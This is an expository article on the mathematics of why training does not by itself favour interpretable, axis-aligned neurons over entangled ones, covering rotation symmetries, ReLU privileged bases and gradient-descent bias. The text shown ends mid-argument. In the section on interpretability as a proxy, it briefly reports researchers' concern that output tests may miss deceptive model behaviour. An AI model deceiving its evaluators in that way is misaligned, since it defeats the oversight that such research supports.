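# Why neural network training does not by itself favour interpretable weights over entangled ones

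## What a loss function measures and what it ignores

Neural networks are the programs behind most current artificial intelligence. People don't write their rules by hand. Instead, a training procedure adjusts a network's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs are right. A large network has billions of weights, and many different settings of them produce equally good outputs. Some of these settings can be much easier for a person to understand than others. Interpretability research, which tries to explain what trained networks compute, would be much easier if training favoured the understandable settings. Whether it does is partly a mathematical question and partly an experimental one.

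A neural network is made of layers, and each layer is made of units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, usually adds another adjustable number called its bias, and passes the sum through a fixed activation function. A common choice is the ReLU, or rectified linear unit, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. A neuron's output for a given input is its activation. Layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers.

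Training starts from random weights and a collection of examples. A loss function compares the network's output on each example with the desired output and returns one number, which is lower the closer the two are. An optimiser, usually some form of gradient descent, works out how the loss would change if each weight moved a little, moves all the weights in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many times. If $f(x; w)$ is the output of a network with weights $w$ on input $x$, and $y$ is the desired output, the loss over $N$ examples is

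$$L(w) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(f(x_i; w),\, y_i\big).$$

The weights enter this formula only through $f$. Two settings of the weights that give the same outputs on every training example therefore have the same loss, even if their hidden layers compute those outputs differently. Developers can add a second term that depends directly on the weights or activations, such as a penalty on large weights, but "the loss" below means only the first term.

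### Two inputs, two hidden units

A very small network can show the consequence. It takes two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between 0 and 1, passes them through two hidden units, and has to output the same two numbers. The loss is the squared error, summed over the two outputs. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studies larger networks of this kind. As in that paper, a matrix $W$, the encoder, computes the hidden activations, $h = Wx$, and its transpose, the decoder, computes the output, $x' = W^{T}h$. For now the network has no biases or activation function, so the units are linear.

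One encoder that works is the obvious one, in which unit 1 copies $x_1$ and unit 2 copies $x_2$. Another turns the hidden activations by 45 degrees (strictly, it also flips one axis, which makes no difference to the argument):

$$h_1 = \frac{x_1 + x_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad h_2 = \frac{x_1 - x_2}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

Its decoder takes the sum and the difference again, which gives $(h_1 + h_2)/\sqrt{2} = x_1$ and $(h_1 - h_2)/\sqrt{2} = x_2$. Both networks have zero loss on every possible input, so no amount of extra training data would give them different losses.

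With a ReLU on the two hidden units, the copying encoder still works because its activations are never negative. The rotated encoder fails whenever $x_2$ is larger than $x_1$, because $h_2$ is then negative and the ReLU sets it to zero.

| Input | Rotated hidden units before the ReLU | After the ReLU | Output | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.71, 0.71) | (1, 0) | 0 |
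| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.71, 0) | (0.71, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 |
| (0.2, 0.8) | (0.71, −0.42) | (0.71, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.18 |
| (0, 1) | (0.71, −0.71) | (0.71, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 |

When the network fails, it returns the average of the two inputs for both outputs, with a squared error of $(x_2 - x_1)^2/2$. If the inputs are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the average loss is 1/24, or about 0.04, compared with zero for the copying encoder. A better decoder could not fix this, because it would receive the same pair of activations for each of the last three inputs in the table.

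With the ReLU in place and the decoder tied to the encoder, only the two readable encoders have zero loss: the one that copies the inputs in order and the one that swaps them. Zero loss requires that neither unit switch off anywhere in the interior of the input range, so no weight can be negative. It also requires that the encoder's transpose undo the encoder, and the only matrices without negative entries that meet this condition are those that reorder the inputs.

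However, whether the loss distinguishes the two encoders depends on the architecture, down to details as small as a bias. If the decoder has its own weights, a mixture such as $h_1 = x_1 + x_2/2$ and $h_2 = x_1/2 + x_2$ also reaches zero loss, because neither sum is ever negative and a suitable decoder can undo the mixing. With biases, even the 45-degree version can reach zero loss. Adding $1/\sqrt{2}$ to $h_2$ before the ReLU keeps it at or above zero for every input, and output biases of −1/2 and +1/2 remove the shift afterwards. Elhage and colleagues saw the same thing in training. When they gave the hidden layer a bias, the biases all became positive and the neurons ended up in the range where a ReLU leaves its input unchanged.

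### Names for the differences

A layer's activations form a point in a space with one coordinate per neuron, and this coordinate system is called the neuron basis. A representation is *axis-aligned* if each concept lies along one coordinate, and *entangled* if each concept lies across several coordinates and each coordinate mixes several concepts. In the small network, the concepts are $x_1$ and $x_2$, so the copying encoder is axis-aligned and the rotated encoder is entangled.

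A single neuron is called *monosemantic* if it responds to one concept and *polysemantic* if it responds to several unrelated ones. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) gives the example of a neuron that fires for both cats and cars. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition of polysemantic, which also requires that changing the neuron's activation by hand affect the network's behaviour on both concepts. Unit 1 of the rotated linear network meets this requirement, since raising its activation by some amount raises both outputs by 0.71 times that amount.

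A layer has a *privileged basis* if the architecture or the training treats its coordinates differently from other directions. A ReLU does this because it acts on each coordinate separately. The architecture of a linear layer singles out no direction. Elhage and colleagues say that a privileged basis encourages concepts to line up with neurons but does not guarantee it.

*Superposition* is a narrower idea than entanglement. It means that a layer stores more concepts than it has dimensions, in directions that overlap. The rotated network does not have it, because its two concepts lie at right angles in two dimensions, and rotating the coordinates back separates them completely. The network would have superposition if it had only one hidden unit, computing $h = x_1 - x_2$, and a ReLU on each output, giving $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$. That single unit would store both concepts,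 and the network would reproduce the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) correctly, but when both concepts are present it would output (0, 0) instead of (1, 1).

Superposition makes polysemantic neurons unavoidable, but they can also appear without it, even in networks with enough neurons to give each concept its own. Bereska and Gavves list two other possible causes. One is that directions are at right angles to each other but not aligned with the neuron axes, as in the rotated network. The other is redundancy that builds up when training adds random noise. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, and the presence of polysemantic neurons is not enough to confirm it.

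### Three claims that need different evidence

People discussing entangled networks often conflate three statements about *solutions*, meaning settings of all the weights that reach a given low loss on the task.

The *indifference claim* is that the loss takes the same value for an aligned solution and for its entangled counterparts. Srinivas states a version of it in *The Multiplicity Problem in Interpreting Model Internals*: developers train models on their outputs and researchers then interpret the internals, although an invertible transformation can make those internals unintelligible without changing what the model does. The claim fails if rotating the hidden layer of an aligned solution raises the loss even with the best possible weights after that layer. This happens with the 45-degree rotation in the ReLU network without biases, so the claim is not universally true. It holds for linear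 layers and needs checking for everything else.

Finding aligned neurons in a trained network would be much weaker evidence that the loss favours them than it seems. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) studied the running vector to which each layer of a transformer, the usual architecture for language models, adds its output. They found that the vector's coordinates have special significance, although in theory they should not. They tentatively attribute this to Adam, a widely used optimiser that rescales its steps separately for each coordinate. If they are right, the coordinates are special because of the optimiser rather than the loss.

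The stronger *opposition claim* is that some entangled solution has a lower loss than every aligned one, so successful training cannot end in an aligned solution. This can happen in the network with one hidden unit. An aligned version has to drop one of the two inputs, but $h = x_1 - x_2$ represents both as long as they rarely occur together. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) analyses such incentives in small models. The opposition claim is false for a task if an aligned solution matches the lowest loss that any network of the same size can reach. With two hidden units, the copying encoder is such a solution because its squared error is zero, the lowest possible value.

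According to the *rarity claim*, only a small share of all solutions are aligned. There are usually infinitely many solutions, so the claim means little without a way to measure that share. Given a measure, one could refute the claim by drawing solutions at random and often finding aligned ones. The claim is true for the linear two-unit network, where every angle of rotation gives zero loss but only quarter turns are aligned. It is false for the tied ReLU network without biases, because both solutions are aligned. Aligned solutions could be very rare and still be the ones that gradient descent finds, since an optimiser does not draw solutions at random. It may have an *implicit bias*, a tendency to reach some solutions rather than others of equal loss, even though no term in the loss favours them.

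### Alignment as a stand-in for interpretability

This matters in practice because testing has limits. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists among the technical obstacles to managing risk both poor understanding of models' inner workings and the failure of pre-release tests to reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be. Barez and colleagues use the term "interpretability gap" for the gap between what models can do and what people know about how they do it, and they worry in particular that tests of outputs might miss deceptive behaviour. Bereska and Gavves observe that if all neurons were monosemantic, explaining a network would be no harder than describing each neuron and its connections. This approach fails for the rotated network, where unit 1 has an activation of 0.71 for both (1, 0) and (0, 1), so its value alone does not identify the input.

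Networks that agree on every output can differ in other ways that matter. For deep linear networks, *Not all solutions are created equal* (2025) shows that solutions with the same input-output mapping vary in how well a simple linear readout can decode them and in how sensitive they are to noise. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) also point out in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* that many of a network's parameters take no part in its computation and may hide the structure of those that do.

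Still, alignment is only a proxy for what interpretability researchers want, because a neuron can respond to exactly one thing that people don't understand. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information, and they say explicitly that it need not have a natural human description. *Toy Models of Superposition* gives the example of AlphaFold, a system that predicts how proteins fold. If AlphaFold discovered a chemical structure that helps with the prediction, people might well not understand it at first, even though a neuron devoted to that structure would be perfectly aligned.

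What counts as a concept also depends on the task. Suppose the small network had to multiply its inputs instead of copying them. Since $x_1 x_2 = \tfrac{1}{4}\big[(x_1 + x_2)^2 - (x_1 - x_2)^2\big]$, the sum and the difference would be natural quantities to compute. The rotated encoder, which was entangled when the task was copying, would have one of them in each neuron. Measuring alignment therefore requires a list of concepts, and researchers do not agree on how to make one. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions of a feature and worked with the last, which defines it as a property of the input that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron. They concede that this definition is slightly circular.

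The proxy also fails in reverse, because an interpretable direction need not align with a single neuron. In the rotated linear network, no neuron represents $x_1$, yet $(h_1 + h_2)/\sqrt{2}$ equals it exactly. Word embeddings, the vectors that language systems use to represent words, have a direction that corresponds to gender, and nobody expects it to coincide with a coordinate. Something similar seems to hold in brains. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) reports that in inferior temporal cortex, a brain area involved in recognising objects, directions that mix several neurons were more interpretable than individual neurons.

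A researcher still has to find those directions. In the two-unit network, they can read them from the decoder's weights because its outputs are labelled. A concept in the middle of a large network has no labelled output, and there are unlimited candidate directions, whereas the neurons form a finite list that a researcher can check one by one.

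## Rotations that leave the loss unchanged, and how rare aligned solutions are among them

In the two-unit linear network, turning the hidden layer by any angle gives another solution with zero loss. The same freedom exists wherever a network multiplies two weight matrices together with no activation function between them. Suppose that a model's output depends on two matrices $U$ and $V$, each with $k$ columns, only through the product $UV^{T}$, so that its loss is $L(U, V) = f(UV^{T})$ for some function $f$. In the small network, $U$ is the decoder, $V^{T}$ is the encoder, and each column belongs to one hidden unit. A $k \times k$ matrix $Q$ is orthogonal if $QQ^{T}$ is the identity matrix, which means that multiplying by $Q$ rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths. Multiplying both factors by $Q$ gives

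$$L(UQ, VQ) = f\big(UQ\,Q^{T}V^{T}\big) = f\big(UV^{T}\big) = L(U, V).$$

Singh (2026) notes in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* that this holds for any $f$, so the rotated solutions would still have equal loss if the outputs were scored differently.

The cancellation works for any invertible matrix $M$, not only for rotations. Replacing $U$ with $UM$ and $V$ with $VM^{-T}$, where $M^{-T}$ is the transposed inverse, leaves the product unchanged, although it may stretch the hidden activations. Stretching can change a penalty on the sum of squared weights, but rotation leaves the penalty the same because it does not change the sum of a matrix's squared entries.

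Statisticians know this as the rotation problem of factor analysis, a method that explains many measurements by a few hidden variables. A rotated set of hidden variables fits the measurements equally well, so the fit alone gives no reason to interpret any one of them. The online notebook *Symmetries of Neural Networks* (2023) applies the same caution to neurons. If one unit represents a particular grandmother's face, there may be equivalent networks in which no single unit does, and training would then have produced the single face unit only because of the starting weights. The notebook also notes that activation functions complicate this argument.

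### Where transformers have this freedom

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream and writes to it through weight matrices. Many transformers first normalise the vector with RMSNorm, which divides it by the root mean square of its coordinates. Rotating the vector does not change its root mean square, so rotating before the normalisation gives the same result as rotating after it.

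According to *ARO* (2026), one can rotate the whole residual stream without changing the model's output, as long as every matrix that writes to the stream applies the rotation and every matrix that reads from the stream undoes it. All layers must use the same rotation because they share the stream. This is the theoretical reason Elhage, Lasenby and Olah did not expect the stream's coordinates to have special significance.

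RMSNorm usually also has a learned gain, a separate multiplier for each coordinate. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) describes how the gain has to change along with the coordinates. If the multipliers all differ, the only orthogonal changes of coordinates that turn one set of multipliers into another are those that reorder the coordinates and flip their signs. However, the gain can be multiplied into the matrices applied to the normalised vector and every multiplier set to 1 without changing the output, and then any rotation works again. A rotated version of the network therefore always exists within the same architecture, though its gain may differ from the original's.

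Attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens, have freedoms of their own. A head decides how much one token should draw on another by computing a query vector $W_Q x$ for the first and a key vector $W_K y$ for the second, and taking their inner product:

$$(W_Q x)^{T}(W_K y) = x^{T}\,W_Q^{T}W_K\,y.$$

Only the product $W_Q^{T}W_K$ matters, so the derivation above applies with $U = W_Q^{T}$ and $V = W_K^{T}$. Many current models restrict this freedom with rotary position embeddings, which rotate each pair of query and key coordinates by an angle that depends on the token's position. A change of coordinates must then leave the scores unchanged at every distance between tokens. According to *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026), only a rotation and a rescaling within each pair do so. For a head with 128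 coordinates, that leaves 64 angles and 64 scale factors, compared with 8,128 independent angles for the full set of rotations in 128 dimensions.

This restriction does not apply to the information that a head moves, because that information passes through a value matrix and then an output matrix, and position affects neither. *GaugeQuant* (2026) looks for rotations that make a model easier to store at low numerical precision. It rotates the values but not the queries and keys, which have too little freedom left for rotating them to help.

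Whether a coordinate has any meaning can depend on where it is in the model. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) points out that a single change of weights can leave the residual stream unchanged while transforming an attention head's queries and keys. Even the angle between two directions in a head's internal space may depend on which of the equivalent weight settings training produced.

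### Where an activation function removes it

Transformers also contain layers that process each token separately, and these layers have an activation function between their two weight matrices. *GaugeQuant* could not hide a rotation in the weights there. For ReLUs, a short argument shows why. Suppose that someone mixes the inputs $z$ of a ReLU layer with an invertible matrix $A$ and hopes to undo the effect afterwards with another matrix, the inverse of $B$. This works if

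$$\mathrm{ReLU}(Az) = B\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z) \quad \text{for every } z.$$

When all entries of $z$ are negative, the right side is zero, so no entry of $Az$ can be positive. This holds for every such $z$ only if $A$ has no negative entries. When all entries of $z$ are positive, neither ReLU has any effect, so $A$ and $B$ must be equal. The inverse of $A$ must satisfy the same equation, so it also has no negative entries. The only matrices that have no negative entries in either themselves or their inverses are those that reorder the coordinates and multiply each by a positive number.

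Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) derive this group in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* and prove a converse. The group consists of exactly those transformations that map the set of positive neuron axes to itself, so the layer's symmetries alone determine where the axes are. This gives a precise meaning to the idea that a ReLU creates a privileged basis. *Relative Representations* (2024) reports that the symmetries of GELU and the sigmoid, two other common activation functions, also reorder the coordinates and multiply each by its own factor.

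The table compares the amounts of freedom for some illustrative layer sizes.

| Part of the network | Changes that leave the output the same | Independent continuous adjustments |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream with RMSNorm, 4,096 coordinates | Any rotation, shared by all layers | 8,386,560 |
| Values and outputs of one head, 128 coordinates | Any invertible mixing | 16,384 |
| Queries and keys of one head, without rotary embeddings | Any invertible mixing | 16,384 |
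| Queries and keys of one head, with rotary embeddings | Rotation and rescaling within each pair | 128 |
| ReLU layer, 10,000 neurons | Reordering and positive rescaling | 10,000 |

Reordering and rescaling the neurons in a ReLU layer leaves the loss unchanged but does not mix the neurons, so it cannot turn an aligned network into an entangled one, or the reverse. The rotation argument therefore does not show that an aligned ReLU layer has an entangled counterpart with the same loss.

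Quite different weights might still compute the same function. According to the survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025), networks with one hidden ReLU layer have no symmetries beyond reordering and rescaling neurons unless two neurons switch on and off at the same boundary. For deeper networks, Grillo and Montúfar (2026) prove in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* that every architecture with at least two inputs and at least two neurons in each hidden layer has an open set of weight settings for which the function determines the weights up to reordering and rescaling.

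A small example shows how much ReLUs reduce redundancy among the parameters. A network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs has 12 weights and biases. Grillo and Montúfar's result implies that, with ReLUs, its functions can vary in 10 independent ways, because each hidden neuron can be rescaled without changing the function, which makes one parameter per neuron redundant. Without ReLUs, the network can only multiply its input by a $2 \times 2$ matrix and add two constants, so its functions can vary in 6 independent ways and half its parameters are redundant.

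An open set may still be a small part of the whole weight space. Grillo and Montúfar also construct an open set of weight settings that can be varied continuously in additional ways without changing what the network computes, even though no smaller version of the network could compute the same functions. In *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023), experiments with randomly initialised networks suggest that extra symmetries become more likely with depth and less likely as the input dimension and width grow together. According to *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026), there is still no general description of the symmetries of networks with more than one hidden layer.

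Spare neurons give a network another way to change its weights without changing the function it computes. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) catalogue the known symmetries of networks with one hidden layer and prove that all of them act on the hidden activations by adding, duplicating or rescaling features, or by reversing these steps. With ReLUs, every equivalent network in the catalogue keeps at least one neuron for each on-off boundary that the function needs, although that neuron may be active on the opposite side. Additional neurons can respond to anything if the next layer's weights cancel them out.

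These additions can overwhelm the useful neurons. Theiss and colleagues describe a hidden layer by how similar its activations are for each pair of inputs, then compare this pattern with an arbitrary reference pattern. For 100 inputs in general position, such as large images, adding 4,949 neurons beyond the minimum can bring the correlation between the two patterns arbitrarily close to 1 or −1 without changing the function. A wide network could therefore have one clean neuron for every concept it uses and still look entangled to someone who examined its neurons at random. Theiss and colleagues also show that choosing the equivalent network with the smallest sum of squared weights removes the additions and, under certain conditions, leaves only one possible pattern. They do not claim that their catalogue covers every network with the same function, and it may not.

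### Free directions that depend on what the network has learned

The symmetries described so far follow from the architecture. Bushnaq and colleagues studied further freedom to change the weights, which arises from the activations of a particular trained network. To test whether a change is free, they measure the average squared difference between the new and old outputs over the training data. This is stricter than comparing losses, because two networks can make different mistakes and still have the same average loss.

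Redundant activations allow some weights to change without changing the training loss. If one neuron's activation always equals a fixed combination of the others' on the training data, the layer's outgoing weights can shift along that combination with no effect. Each such redundancy gives every neuron in the next layer one direction in which its incoming weights can change freely, so a next layer with 1,000 neurons gains 1,000 free directions. The simplest case is a neuron that never switches on, because its outgoing weights can take any value. Small changes to a layer's incoming weights also have no effect, at least to a first approximation, if they only move its activations in a direction that doesn't affect the network's outputs.

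Groups of ReLU neurons that switch on and off together allow further changes that leave the loss unchanged. The layer acts linearly within such a group, so we can mix the neurons and undo the mixing afterwards, as long as the mixing matrix has no negative entries. If the incoming weights are linearly independent, a group of $s$ neurons has $s^2$ free directions, of which only $s$ are ordinary rescalings. A layer of 100 neurons has 100 free directions if all the firing patterns differ, 1,000 if the neurons form ten groups of ten, and 10,000 if they all fire together. The two-unit network with a bias forms a single group because both of its neurons were always on.

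Rotating the residual stream preserves the output for every input, whereas moving along the free directions that Bushnaq and colleagues describe preserves it only on the training data, so the output could change on new inputs. In real networks the redundancies are also approximate, so the number of free directions depends on how much change in the output one tolerates.

Free directions matter for the rarity claim because they affect how much of weight space a solution occupies. Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of the region where the loss is within $\epsilon$ of its minimum. If a network has $N$ weights, $N_{\text{free}}$ of them can vary freely, and the loss rises quadratically in the remaining directions, then

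$$V(\epsilon) \propto \epsilon^{(N - N_{\text{free}})/2}.$$

If one type of solution has two more free directions than another, its volume relative to the other type's grows by a factor of 100 each time $\epsilon$ shrinks by a factor of 100. On these grounds, singular learning theory, a mathematical account of learning in models with redundant parameters, predicts that networks tend towards solutions with more free directions. However, its results describe an idealised Bayesian learner, and applying them to gradient descent requires further assumptions.

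The volume formula has no term for the neuron axes. A solution can gain free directions when neurons go unused or fire together, which could happen in an aligned or an entangled network. Bushnaq and colleagues argue heuristically that modular networks, whose parts interact little, have more free directions. If that is right, volume would favour at least one kind of structure that makes a network easier to understand.

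Researchers can also use this freedom after training. Bushnaq and colleagues show how to choose new coordinates for a ReLU network with redundant activations and synchronised neurons. For each free direction that these redundancies create, the new coordinates remove at least one interaction between variables in neighbouring layers, without changing the network's outputs on the training data.

### Counting the aligned rotations

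For a layer where every rotation gives the same loss, the rotations are the orthogonal matrices in $k$ dimensions, a continuous family with $k(k-1)/2$ independent angles. If a solution is aligned and its concepts are at right angles, the only matrices that keep it exactly aligned are those that reorder the coordinates and flip signs. There are finitely many of these ($2^k k!$), so a rotation drawn uniformly at random has zero probability of being exactly aligned.

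Exact alignment is too strict a standard, since a neuron that devotes nearly all its activity to one concept would be good enough for most purposes. A concept's direction in the hidden layer is a unit vector, and one can call it nearly aligned if some coordinate exceeds 0.95 in size. In three dimensions the probability is easy to work out. Each coordinate of a random point on a sphere is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, so it exceeds 0.95 in size 5% of the time. Two coordinates cannot both do so, because their squares would add up to more than 1, and the total for three coordinates is therefore 15%. In $k$ dimensions the same reasoning gives

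$$p_k = k\;\frac{\int_{0.95}^{1}(1-t^2)^{(k-3)/2}\,dt}{\int_{0}^{1}(1-t^2)^{(k-3)/2}\,dt}.$$

| Dimensions | Independent angles | Exactly aligned matrices | Chance that a random direction is nearly aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 8 | 40% |
| 3 | 3 | 48 | 15% |
| 5 | 10 | 3,840 | 1.8% |
| 10 | 45 | 3.7 billion | 0.0076% |

For a single concept, about one direction in 13,000 is nearly aligned in ten dimensions, and in 100 dimensions the chance is below $10^{-48}$. Having every concept nearly aligned at once is even less likely. In three dimensions, about 4.5% of rotations bring every concept into near alignment.

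The result depends heavily on the threshold for alignment. Lowering it to 0.7, which requires only about half of the direction's squared length to lie along one neuron, raises the chance in ten dimensions from 0.0076% to about 16%. The result also depends on drawing rotations uniformly. The larger family of all invertible mixings has no uniform probability distribution, because the mixings can stretch the activations without limit, so a claim about how rare aligned solutions are in that family must specify another distribution.

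An optimiser's implicit bias could still make aligned solutions common among trained networks, but plain gradient descent favours no rotation over another if the starting weights are drawn from a Gaussian distribution with the same variance for every entry. Any rotated copy of a start is then as likely as the original. Singh shows that the gradients rotate along with the weights, so a rotated start leads to a solution rotated in the same way. Gradient descent may strongly favour some products $UV^{T}$ over others, but all rotations of the resulting factors are equally likely, so the percentages in the table apply to the trained network. This argument does not hold for Adam, because it adjusts each coordinate separately.

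The count also does not apply to layers where rotation changes the loss. For a ReLU layer, most of the rotated networks in the count are not solutions. Whether aligned solutions are rare there depends on which functions reach a low loss and which neurons each function requires, and counting rotations does not determine either.

### An impossibility theorem for learning without labels

Researchers in representation learning reached a related conclusion, starting from the assumption that a few independent factors, such as an object's shape, size and position, generate the data. A representation is *disentangled* if changing one factor changes only one of its coordinates. This is the same as being axis-aligned when the concepts are the generating factors. Many methods try to learn such representations from unlabelled data, usually by adding a term to the loss that encourages independent coordinates.

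Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) prove in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no unsupervised method can learn disentangled representations for arbitrary data. Let $z$ be a list of at least two independent factors whose joint probability density is the product of their separate densities. Then there are infinitely many invertible functions $f$ such that $f(z)$ has the same distribution as $z$, while every coordinate of $f(z)$ depends on every factor almost everywhere. A model that generates the data from $f(z)$ produces the same data as the model that uses $z$. A method that uses only the data therefore cannot determine which model is the true one, even though a representation that is disentangled for one is entangled for the other.

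The proof constructs $f$ around a rotation:

1. Replace each factor by its percentile, which makes it uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Convert each percentile into the corresponding value of a standard Gaussian.
3. Multiply the resulting vector by an orthogonal matrix with no zero entries. A cloud of independent standard Gaussians looks the same from every direction, so its distribution does not change.
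4. Reverse the first two steps to return to the original distribution.

If two factors are uniform between 0 and 1 and the orthogonal matrix is the sum-and-difference matrix from the two-unit network, the factors (0.9, 0.5) become roughly (0.82, 0.82), and (0.9, 0.9) become roughly (0.96, 0.5). Only the second factor has changed, but both new coordinates are different. Rotating the factors directly would have turned the square of possible values into a diamond, which would be detectable in the data. Converting the factors to Gaussian variables before the rotation and back afterwards avoids this, which is why the theorem also covers distributions that are not symmetric under rotation.

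The proof puts no limits on how the factors produce the data. Locatello and colleagues acknowledge that real data may have structure that a well-chosen method could exploit. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that some models may naturally converge to the disentangled solution in practice. Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six existing methods on seven image datasets with 50 random starts for each setting. The random start and the strength of the added term seemed to matter more than the choice of method. They found no reliable way to pick out the well-disentangled models without access to the true factors.

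The theorem does not cover supervised training, where each example comes with the desired output. Labels carry information that the inputs alone do not, which could in principle distinguish $z$ from $f(z)$. Ordinary labels often fail to do so because of the symmetry at the start of this section, since a linear layer that computes the output from the representation can undo any rotation. *Representation Learning Through Latent Canonicalizations* (2020) notes that any rotation of the factors is equally easy to decode linearly, and that the benefit of axis alignment is to human readers. The theorem also does not support the opposition claim, because the entangled model fits the data exactly as well as the disentangled one.

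### Assumptions that make the axes recoverable

Other results show when the original factors can be recovered. The oldest concerns independent component analysis (ICA), which tries to separate mixed signals into independent sources. If the mixing is linear and the sources are not Gaussian, the data determine the sources up to their order and scale. *Leveraging Task Structures for Improved Identifiability in Neural Network Representations* (2023) notes that the classical theory needs the non-Gaussian assumption. If the sources were Gaussian, the data would form the round cloud from the proof above, in which no direction is special. The mixing must also be linear, which rules out the conversion to percentiles that Locatello and colleagues use.

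A more direct solution is to label the factors themselves. With these labels, a method can recover the factors up to their order and sign, according to *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023). This requires a list of the concepts in advance.

*Towards efficient representation identification in supervised learning* (2022) shows that a network can recover hidden factors from the labels of only a few tasks if the factors cause those labels and training forces the coordinates of the representation to be statistically independent. Its practical method, ERM-ICA, approximates this with ordinary training followed by independent component analysis (ICA).

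*Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity* (2022) instead restricts how the tasks use the representation. Many tasks share one representation, and each has its own linear readout that is trained to use few coordinates. Suppose a task depends on only the first of two factors. With an aligned representation, its readout weights can be (1, 0), but after a 45-degree rotation they must be (0.71, 0.71). The sum of squared weights is 1 in both cases, but the number of non-zero weights rises from one to two and the sum of absolute values rises from 1 to 1.41. A penalty on the number of non-zero weights or on the sum of absolute values therefore favours the aligned version, even though both versions make identical predictions.

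## Which solution gradient descent picks when many fit equally well

When many solutions have the same loss, the starting weights and the update rule determine which one training reaches. The simplest case is linear regression with fewer examples than weights. For example, suppose a model predicts $\beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2$ and has one training example, the input (2, 1) with desired output 5. Every pair of weights with $2\beta_1 + \beta_2 = 5$ fits it perfectly, including (2.5, 0), (2, 1) and (0, 5).

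The gradient of the squared error is

$$\nabla L = 2\,(2\beta_1 + \beta_2 - 5)\,(2, 1),$$

which is always a multiple of the input. Gradient descent from (0, 0) can therefore only move along the line through (2, 1), and it stops at (2, 1) itself. Among all the solutions, this one has the smallest sum of squared weights: 5, compared with 6.25 for (2.5, 0) and 25 for (0, 5).

The same reasoning works with more examples and more weights. Every gradient is a combination of the training inputs, while any two solutions differ by a vector at right angles to all of those inputs. Gradient descent from zero never adds such a vector, which would make the weights longer without improving the fit. From any other start, it reaches the solution nearest to that start, as Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020) note in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*. For example, starting at (1, 0)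 leads to (2.2, 0.6).

This bias is implicit, since the loss contains no term for the size of the weights. It does not favour using few inputs. Gradient descent from zero does not find the solution (2.5, 0), which ignores the second input and has the smallest sum of absolute weights, 2.5 compared with 3 for (2, 1). A penalty on the sum of squared weights is called an L2 penalty, or weight decay, and a penalty on the sum of absolute weights is called an L1 penalty.

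### Low rank without alignment

When a model multiplies two weight matrices, as in the product $UV^{T}$ from the previous section, small starting weights give gradient descent a different bias, towards products of low rank, which respond to only a few independent directions of the input. The gradient for $U$ contains $V$ as a factor, and the gradient for $V$ contains $U$, so a direction in which both are tiny grows slowly at first and faster as it gets stronger. The directions that matter most for the data grow first, and they may fit the examples before the others become noticeable.

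Woodworth and colleagues tested this on matrix completion, where a model is given some entries of a table and must fill in the rest. When the initial weights were small enough, gradient descent nearly minimised the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the product's singular values (the strengths of its independent directions), and it recovered the missing entries of a low-rank table. When the initial weights were large, it behaved as if it were minimising the sum of squared entries, which recovers a $d \times d$ table only once the number of known entries is of the order of $d^2$. Woodworth and colleagues proved this pattern only for a restricted type of measurement that excludes matrix completion, so their evidence for matrix completion is experimental.

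Low rank limits how many directions a hidden layer uses, but the nuclear norm depends only on the product of the weight matrices, so it does not determine how those directions align with the neurons. Suppose the two-unit linear network has to output $x_1$ twice and ignore $x_2$. One rank-one solution has $x_1$ in unit 1 and nothing in unit 2, while its 45-degree rotation has $0.71\,x_1$ in both units.

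### Why gradient descent has no preference for the input axes

The previous section rotated hidden layers, which a ReLU usually prevents. Rotating the *inputs* leads to a separate argument that holds for any activation function. Li, Zhang and Arora (2020) sketch it in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, starting with linear regression:

1. Let the columns of $X$ be the training inputs and let $y$ be the desired outputs. With step size $\eta$, gradient descent updates the weights by $w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta X(X^{T}w_t - y)$.
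2. Suppose that a second person records the same inputs in rotated coordinates, as $UX$ for an orthogonal matrix $U$, and starts from the rotated weights $Uw_0$.
3. Both models make the same predictions at the start, because $(UX)^{T}Uw_0 = X^{T}w_0$, so their errors are also the same.
4. The second person's update is then $U$ times the original update, and the new weights are $Uw_1$. Repeating this step gives $Uw_t$ at every later time.
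5. After training, the two models agree on every new input, provided that each person uses their own coordinates.
6. With the Gaussian starting weights from the previous section, the second person can also draw a fresh start and still get the same distribution of trained models, up to the rotation.

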